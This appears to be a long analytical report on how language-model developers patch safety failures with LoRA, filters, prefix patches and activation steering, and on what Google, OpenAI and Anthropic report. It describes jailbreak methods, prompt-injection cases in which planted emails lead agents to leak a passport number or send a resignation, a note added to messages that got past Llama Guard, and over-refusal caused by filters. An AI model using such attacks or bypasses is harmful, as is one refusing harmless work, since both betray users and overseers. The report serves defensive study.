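The rank is unlikely to explain why LoRA failed in some experiments. Both groups trained with LLaMA-Factory, whose default rank is 8, and Mou and colleagues found that changing the rank had only a slight effect. The learning rate is a more likely explanation because it was ten times higher in the experiments where LoRA failed. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA models with nearly identical accuracy on a new task could differ greatly in how much they had forgotten, depending on the learning rate and α. With some settings, LoRA forgot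 more than full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues took their LoRA learning rate from the method's official implementation, and that rate may have been too high for this purpose.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, suggest that the protection also depends on which ability is being protected. They trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on plain refusals. Rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their scores in mathematics, science and code close to the original. With Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, LoRA did not give a good trade-off between safety and general performance.

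They explain the difference with a simplified linear model, in which the damage to an existing ability is at most proportional to:

(rank of the LoRA update − rank that the new behaviour needs) ÷ intrinsic dimension of the ability

The intrinsic dimension of an ability is roughly the number of directions over which it is spread. On this account, a little unnecessary change harms a simpler skill such as instruction following but not a complex one such as mathematical reasoning. That would be consistent with a patch that lowers IFEval scores but not MMLU or mathematics scores.

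The account assumes that the directions carrying the old ability and the new behaviour are perpendicular, which is much of what is in dispute. Xue and Mirzasoleiman judged by intuition, without measuring, that instruction following has a lower intrinsic dimension. They tested instruction following with reading and common-sense questions rather than instructions with checkable conditions. If the Qwen2 experiment used rank 1, their default, the update could not have had more rank than safety needed, so the formula would predict no damage.

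None of this fully explains the two-stage collapse. LoRA refusal training alone lowered Llama's IFEval score by 16 points and LoRA DPO alone lowered it by 8, but applying both in sequence lowered it by 50. For Qwen, the separate losses were 13 and 3 points, and the combined loss was 35. After both stages, Llama scored 10.3 on GPQA, well below chance, so it was probably refusing many questions or giving unusable answers, as in the earlier MMLU collapse.

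Intruder dimensions could be part of the cause, since Shuttleworth and colleagues found that they build up when LoRA trains a model on one task after another, and that such models tend to forget more of the earlier tasks. But Llama's MMLU score stayed within a point of its original value through the three rounds of LoRA refusal training described earlier, so repeated LoRA training doesn't always cause a collapse. Those rounds used the lower learning rate and no DPO, and instruction following wasn't tested.

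An experiment that trained patches on both datasets at both learning rates, with and without a DPO stage, would distinguish between most of these explanations. Until then, a developer using LoRA for safety updates has reason to start with the lower learning rate, avoid adding DPO after refusal training, and test every patch on instruction following and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as well as on multiple-choice questions.

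## Can new attacks be handled without retraining the model?

A developer can also respond to a new attack without changing the model's weights. The main options are to screen requests with a separate filter, add a learned prefix to every prompt, or alter the model's internal activations while it answers. The developer can switch any of these off to restore the original model, but while in use, each can also affect responses to ordinary inputs.

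### Filters that learn from a few examples

A filter is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. An input filter reads the user's request before the main model answers it, and an output filter reads the answer. If the filter lets a request through, the main model answers as it would without the filter. A filter therefore can't make the model worse at mathematics, but it can block requests the model should have answered.

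*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes updating a filter quickly after each new attack instead of trying to build a model that resists every attack in advance. In the invented proofreading case, the developer would train the filter, rather than the main model, on variants of the attack and an equal number of ordinary prompts.

The test used six published jailbreak methods. It also included a version of each method modified in a way the filter had not seen in training, to imitate an attacker who adapts.

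| Method | Form used in training | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the request until it works | Adds misspellings, random characters and translated words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also tells it how to begin its answer |
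| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Steers a conversation gradually towards the request | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Writes the request in a Caesar cipher or number code | Uses Morse code |

The filter, an open safety classifier called Llama-Guard-2-8B, protected GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each attack method, the researchers had a language model attempt 1,000 imitations of one successful attack. After training on these, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the methods it had seen and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. When the researchers repeated the original examples instead, the success rate across both test sets was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all the imitations. Text-matching rules written by a language model also stopped most of the attacks in their original form but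 did much worse on the variants.

Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but the test was lenient. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and automatic tools had removed inappropriate content, so few would have resembled attacks. The ordinary examples used to train the filter also came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped the result.

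The filter gives each prompt a score and blocks those above a threshold. To keep refusals down, they also moved the threshold after training so that the system refused the same share of prompts in the training data as before. This keeps the number of wrongly blocked prompts the same, but which prompts are wrongly blocked can change. In the proofreading case, the filter could start blocking harmless half-finished guides and stop blocking some other harmless prompts.

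Attackers can also target the filter. Llama Guard initially blocked every many-shot attack because its input included the harmful examples. The researchers got past it by adding a note to each message saying the message was safe. Rapid response also works only after someone notices a successful attack. Peng and colleagues therefore think it suits cases where each failure does little harm, and may be inadequate where a single answer could do serious damage.

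### What filters cost in live use

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters for a large commercial model. It trains the filters on examples generated from a written set of rules about what to allow and block, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested filters designed to block chemical-weapons content on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals. Given the sample size, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 points. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by nearly a quarter.

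*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic. For the service in the earlier example, with 10 million harmless requests a day, that would mean 5,000 wrong refusals, compared with 38,000 at a rate of 0.38%. The newer system first screens exchanges with a very lightweight classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, and it passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model.

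Such averages don't show which kinds of requests are wrongly blocked. Suppose 1% of requests concern chemistry or biology and all the wrongly blocked requests are among them. An overall rate of 0.05% then means the filter blocks 5% of the harmless questions on those subjects. A chemistry student would often notice a filter that most other users never notice.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how large this effect can be. Anthropic launched it with almost all biology questions blocked. When a filter blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead, so a false alarm gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than none. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered this switch the day after launch, although Fable 5 answered it normally within days.

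Anthropic also updated the filter on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded to the finding with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. By June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The announcement gives no figure for the increase.

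Users may have gained little safety in return. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in presenting the bypass as minor, but if its account is right, the update made ordinary programming harder to block help that attackers could easily get elsewhere. A spokesperson similarly warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms from another Fable 5 filter, which covers requests to help develop advanced AI models, as the company adapted it to new threats.

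An update can also make a filter less strict. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to allow more harmless uses and retrained it. In its tests, biology requests were switched to the weaker model about 85% less often, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research questions with both beneficial and dangerous uses. Part of the drop came from changing what the classifier was supposed to block, so the 85% doesn't measure how much better it became at telling harmless questions from harmful ones.

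### Filters can forget too

Repeatedly retraining a filter raises the same problems as repeatedly retraining the main model. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) presents a filter that looks for prompts unlike its training data and uses LoRA to learn from them. The paper describes catastrophic forgetting as a common concern with this design and tests the filter for it after updates.

A filter can also be kept up to date without having people label new conversations every week. Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector at regular intervals on labels it had produced itself. They found that this worked because the attacks in their data changed slowly, so the detector could still label most new prompts correctly. If a new kind of attack arrived suddenly, the detector might label it harmless and then train on that error.

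*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest published series of filter updates. The team put a 1.7-billion-parameter filter, sold by the Chinese company Sangfor, through six rounds of updates in live use. The new threats included harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese and requests for help with gambling. Each round started from the current filter, so small changes could accumulate.

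In each round, staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. The current filter labels these examples, and the training data is rebalanced towards whichever kind, harmful or harmless, the filter gets wrong. Ming and colleagues found that a filter facing an unfamiliar threat usually either blocks nearly everything of that type or lets nearly everything through, so training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples doesn't correct it.

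When the threat is a new subject, every harmless example is also about that subject, such as advice on avoiding gambling. This is meant to avoid the shortcut of refusing every request about the subject.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. Ming and colleagues report that the filter kept its general screening ability over the six rounds. Several of them work for the company that sells the filter, but the result suggests that a filter can be updated repeatedly without losing that ability.

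A filter is also easier to check than a retrained language model. The developer can run the old and new filters on last week's traffic and read every prompt that only the new one blocks. To check a new checkpoint of the main model on the same traffic, the developer would have to generate every answer again and find a way to compare the new answers with the old ones.

### Prefix patches

The prefix patches of Arif and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and place 50 learned vectors, or "virtual tokens", before every prompt. For Llama-2-7B, this increases the parameter count by only 0.003%. The researchers first train the patch to reproduce answers from a safer model, then refine it with DPO. Initialising the vectors from the representation of a short instruction, such as "Generate a safe response", gave better results than initialising them randomly.

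Training a patch against toxic language took about 1.7 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) and 1,079 examples. The patch is 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model, which matters if customers run the model on their own computers. The safer model took about 96 GPU-hours to train, but it used 23 times as many examples, which probably explains much of the difference.

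LoRA trained on the same data is a fairer comparison. At rank 16, it reduced toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, and took 2.3 hours to train. Arif and colleagues found that LoRA slowed the model by 24% and the prefix slowed it by only 2.5%. A developer can avoid LoRA's slowdown by adding the trained matrices to the original weights, but the update is then no longer a separate file.

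Unlike a filter, a prefix affects the answer to every request. The toxicity patch lowered Aya-23's MMLU score by five points overall, but by more in some subjects, from 66% to 52% on computer security and from 77% to 66% on world religions. A patch that suppressed toxicity less aggressively might have done less damage.

MMLU can also miss a loss of variety in a model's output. With a patch against gender bias, Vicuna-7B continued both "My friend likes gray color, and" and "My friend likes collecting, and" by describing a friend who "is very social and outgoing" and always eager to learn new things. The patch removed the gendered pronouns, but the continuations no longer reflected the prompts.

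A third patch, which taught models to refuse harmful requests, cut the attack success rate from about 70% to zero on three models that earlier fine-tuning had made very compliant. These rates were measured only on harmful requests, so they don't show whether the patch also made the models refuse harmless ones. A written instruction to give safe responses requires no training but was less effective, leaving success rates of 28% to 57%.

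Prefixes also become less convenient as they accumulate. Twelve prefixes placed one after another would add 600 virtual tokens to every request. In the three-risk experiment described earlier, freezing the old prefixes did not stop new ones from undoing the effects of the old ones.

### Steering the model's activations

Activation steering changes the model's internal state while it processes a prompt. In its simplest form, software adds a fixed vector to the activations in some of the layers:

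new activations = old activations + α × refusal direction

Here α sets the strength of the push. The weights stay the same, and adding a vector takes almost no computing time. Because the push also makes the model refuse more harmless prompts, newer methods are designed to apply it only to harmful requests.

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) compared four steering methods. AST steers every prompt equally. CAST steers only when the activations match a pattern learned from harmful prompts. AlphaSteer calculates the steering for each prompt separately, with a formula designed to give almost none for ordinary prompts. AdaSteer varies the steering strength along two directions, one linked to refusal and one to harmfulness.

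They first collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours kept the structure of the request but changed its subject, and five reused its alarming words in a harmless question. For the immobiliser guide, the neighbours might include a half-finished guide to changing a car battery and a question about how immobilisers prevent theft.

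The table gives averages over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30.4 | 98.4 | – |
| AST | 90.2 | 51.5 | −16.5 |
| AdaSteer | 85.3 | 83.1 | −6.0 |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8 | 89.7 | −7.0 |
| CAST | 72.5 | 80.3 | −1.3 |

MMLU loss was a poor predictor of refusals of harmless neighbours. CAST had the smallest MMLU loss but caused more of these refusals than AlphaSteer, which lost five times as much on MMLU. The gap between the two measures was widest on Llama-3.1-8B, where CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but reduced the share of harmless neighbours answered from 97.1% to 70.8%.

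The errors also differed in kind. On the same Llama model, AlphaSteer rarely made the model refuse harmless prompts that contained alarming words, but often made it refuse harmless prompts structured like the harmful request. Its formula protects only prompts that resemble the ordinary data used to fit it, and that data may have contained few prompts with this structure.

These percentages are uncertain by several points. When the researchers generated the neighbouring prompts with GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large, the share that Llama answered under CAST fell from 70.8% to 60.6%. The automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on 92.6% of 202 answers, but it missed refusals more often than it mislabelled other answers as refusals, so the true losses on harmless prompts may be slightly larger.

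On small models, AST refused more harmful prompts and AlphaSteer answered more harmless neighbours, but the reverse was true on Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters. There, AST raised refusals of harmful prompts only to 62.5% and left 94.5% of harmless neighbours answered. AlphaSteer raised those refusals to 79.7%, but the share of harmless neighbours answered fell to 74.8%.

Canesse and colleagues fitted each method once per model, so they did not test repeated updates. They warn that when a developer repairs many failures, the repairs may interfere with one another and the model may increasingly refuse harmless prompts.

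### Choosing between them

| | Filter | Prefix patch | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to update | 16–24 hours in Sangfor's system | About 1.7 GPU-hours of training, plus testing | 100 to 1,500 example prompts or pairs, plus tuning |
| Undoing an update | Restore the previous filter | Remove the prefix | Stop adding the vector |
| Running cost | About 1% for Anthropic's newest system, nearly a quarter for its first | About 2.5% | Very small for a fixed vector |
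| Where errors fall | Harmless requests that resemble attacks | Potentially every answer | Mostly harmless look-alikes, but also general ability |

Saving training time is a weak reason to choose any of these methods over retraining the weights, since the plain refusal training described earlier took less than two hours on a model of similar size. Testing usually takes longer than training, and filters are quicker to test because the developer only needs to examine the requests they block.

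Filters also let a developer set different rules for different users. Anthropic gives some organisations access to Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. A developer could relax a filter for a verified security team without training a second model, whereas a refusal trained into the weights would apply to everyone using that model.

None of these methods protects a model whose weights the developer has published, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter, prefix or steering vector. Safety training in the weights is harder to remove, although the fine-tuning experiments described earlier show that it can also be lost.

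## What have developers reported about models in use?

Google and OpenAI both train their models against new attacks and report that general ability did not suffer. Most of their published evidence compares successive releases, which differ in far more than their safety training. OpenAI has also tested one small model before and after such training. The model's scores held steady in science and mathematics but fell by about five points in ordinary conversation.

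### How Google trained Gemini 2.5

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe training that Google DeepMind added while developing Gemini 2.5. It targets prompt injection against a model that reads a user's email or calendar. For example, an attacker might send an email telling the model to forward the user's passport number.

The team first generated a wide range of conversations in which the model uses tools for someone and can access invented private information. They then ran automated attacks on these conversations and used the successful attacks to produce many thousands more.

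The team had the model itself generate training answers for the attacked conversations. They added a warning at the end of the prompt not to expose private information, and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A second model then compared each answer with the user's request, without seeing the email. The team discarded answers that did something the user had not asked for.

This method keeps the training answers close to what the model would normally write. Shi and colleagues hoped this would limit any loss of quality, as it did in Xie and colleagues' experiment on a reasoning model. The Gemini answers also complete the user's task, so training on them is less likely to teach the model to refuse as a shortcut. Google mixed this data into Gemini's general training data, whose ordinary examples would have acted as replay.

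### Old attacks and adapted attacks

The team first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The team then used the same methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often the attacks got each model to send out a passport number. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

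| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 (%) | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP (ordinary language) | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor Critic (ordinary language) | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
| Beam Search (random-looking text) | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

Training almost eliminated the random-looking attacks but barely affected the best ordinary-language attack on the calendar. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's resistance if they had stopped at the first test. Adding the warning to the newly trained model's prompt cut the calendar attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection against this attack came from the warning.

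### Evidence on Gemini's general ability

Shi and colleagues conclude that developers can train models against attacks without a noticeable loss in their other abilities. Their main evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models' answers. That score was on par with those of other leading models at the time.

Gemini's score of 1392 shows that a model trained on attack data can compete, but not how much that data lowered its score, if at all, because there is no score for a copy trained without it. On the leaderboard's scale, a gap of 20 points means that voters prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. A score of 1392 would look respectable even if Gemini would have scored 20 points higher without the attack data.

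The leaderboard also mostly tests conversation, whereas this training seems more likely to harm tool use. For example, a model that has learned to ignore instructions in emails might not comply when a user asks it to do whatever a manager's email requests.

The team did make matched comparisons for an earlier model, Gemini 1.5, but they tested defences added around the model rather than training. They had the model summarise 1,000 harmless spam emails under ten different prompts, with and without each defence, and scored the summaries automatically. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, average quality was 0.287 with no defence and between 0.283 and 0.305 with three defences that alter the prompt. One of these, which shows the model examples of attacks, lowered quality to as low as 0.12 when the examples came after the email. The same test on two copies of Gemini 2.5, one trained without the attack data,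 would have measured part of the training's effect on general behaviour.

### OpenAI's Atlas loop

Google added its attack data while developing a new release, but OpenAI has updated an agent already in use. The agent is part of OpenAI's Atlas browser and can read web pages, click and type for the user. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it finds attacks on this agent and trains against them.

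The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning, with rewards for successful attacks. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again. In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

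OpenAI trains updated versions of its Atlas browser agent mainly on attacks that currently succeed. One round had already produced a new checkpoint, which OpenAI released to all Atlas users. OpenAI's post has no figures for how well the new checkpoint handles ordinary browsing or how many more attacks it resists.

Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, said that this kind of testing catches obvious failures but does not fix the underlying problem (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He wanted clearer limits on what agents may do and whose instructions they follow.

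The attacks are also changing in a way that could make over-refusal worse. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. Such an email can look much like a normal message from a colleague. Wang and colleagues saw a similar shift towards ordinary-looking attacks in their laboratory contest.

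### Training every release on automated attacks

OpenAI has since made this kind of training part of each major release. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model trained against many defender models at once. OpenAI used the attacker to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It had trained earlier models on attacks from weaker versions, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement.

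The defenders are rewarded for resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, so refusing everything does not earn the reward. OpenAI also mixed the attacks into GPT-5.6's training on many other kinds of task. In the harder tests, the researchers trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some types of task from training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case. On attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

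Automated attackers can also find flaws in the scoring, which could teach the defender bad habits. In one example, the defender was told not to use Unicode symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program that checked the answers counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Training on that example would reward the defender for declining a reasonable request. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such ambiguities.

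OpenAI's announcement of this work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), acknowledges that a model can look safer just by refusing more or becoming less capable. OpenAI reports that it tested general ability and over-refusal and found that normal capabilities "remain unaffected", but it gives no scores. Wallace and colleagues also say they measured over-refusal, but they report results only on attacks.

### Over-refusal in system cards

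Developers usually publish a system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, with each major release. In a chart in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra, which it also trained on automated attacks, refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 and answers harmful ones more safely. Astra also resisted 99.79% of the hidden-instruction attacks in OpenAI's internal test, up from 96.23%. The reported drop in over-refusal contrasts with the experiment by Akhondzadeh and colleagues, in which repeated updates made Qwen refuse more harmless requests.

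That is the best evidence from a commercial developer that repeated training against attacks need not make a model steadily more reluctant. It doesn't show that the training itself did not increase refusals, because OpenAI may have reduced over-refusal by other means at the same time. For instance, it trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as high risk, which should reduce the need to refuse other users.

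Anthropic's figures are harder to use. In June 2026, the company reported "very low rates of over-refusal" for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The models did worse than their predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing the written instructions that claude.ai gives the models, without retraining them. It described Sonnet 5's performance as comparable to Sonnet 4.6's.

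The clearest published corrections for excessive refusals have been to filters, such as the biology classifier that Anthropic loosened in August. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than Opus 5's.

Scores from successive OpenAI system cards can't be joined into a single series. OpenAI warns that they are generally not comparable, because its policies, test sets and graders change. The older models in a table may also be later versions than the ones OpenAI originally tested.

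The choice of test prompts can also favour the new model. OpenAI built its main set of difficult safety prompts around cases that its existing models handled badly. A new model that was no better overall but failed on different prompts would probably score higher on that set.

### Why comparing releases cannot isolate an update

The difference between two releases combines the effects of everything that changed between them:

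change in score = effect of other improvements + effect of the safety training

Suppose better data and longer training would have raised a model's instruction-following score from 80 to 86, but safety training lowered it by 4 points. The developer would report a rise from 80 to 82 and no regression, even though the safety training had removed most of the improvement.

The same problem affects the security results. Gemini 2.5 was more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. The adversarial data may therefore have helped more than the table shows. But the 1,799 old attacks were tailored to Gemini 2.0 and might have worked less well on any new model. Wallace and colleagues found that attacks developed against one defender often failed against others.

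Filters can also affect a model's test scores. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its tasks to a weaker model. Another tester, Vals AI, published one score that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Measuring the effect of training would also require scores for the model without its filters.

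A developer can isolate the effect of a safety update only by training two copies of a model identically except for the attack data, or by testing one model immediately before and after the update. Repeating a full training run for a leading model would be very expensive, but branching from a late checkpoint would cost much less. An update like the one to Atlas is easier still to test, because the developer already has both versions.

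### One model before and after

OpenAI did make such a comparison on a smaller model. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives priority to OpenAI's instructions, then the app developer's, then the user's, and finally any text the model reads through its tools. A model that always followed this ranking would ignore instructions hidden in an email.

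During training, an attacker model wrote messages that tried to make GPT-5-Mini break a higher-ranking rule, and a program checked whether GPT-5-Mini broke it. To discourage the model from refusing by default, some examples contained a password it was allowed to share, and refusing counted as a failure. The researchers also mixed in a small set of general tasks, such as writing and tool use. Scores in the table range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

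| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the ranking under attack (average of 16 tests) | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Resisting human attackers who adapt | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score, based on style | 0.46 | 0.40 |
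| Harmless requests answered (TensorTrust) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Harmless requests answered (IH-Challenge) | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Guo and colleagues call the losses in the two conversation measures slight, but losses of that size would fail a release rule that allows a drop of one point. On a small test, a five-point drop could be due to chance. Detecting a drop that size reliably would take about 1,350 questions per version if the two versions answered different questions, and fewer if both answered the same ones.

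The science result doesn't rule out a loss either. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if 5% of the outcomes changed, even a paired comparison could reliably detect only drops of about 4.5 points or more.

Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern after a single update to open models, where multiple-choice scores held up better than scores for written replies. Refusals don't seem to explain the lower chat scores here, since the model still answered 90% of the harmless TensorTrust requests. Its perfect score on the other set of harmless requests is weaker evidence, because it had trained on similar examples. Part of the loss was probably in how the answers were written, which neither a refusal count nor a knowledge test would detect.

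The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust* describes the retrained version as an internal model, so these figures may not apply to any model that customers used. They also cover only one round of training.
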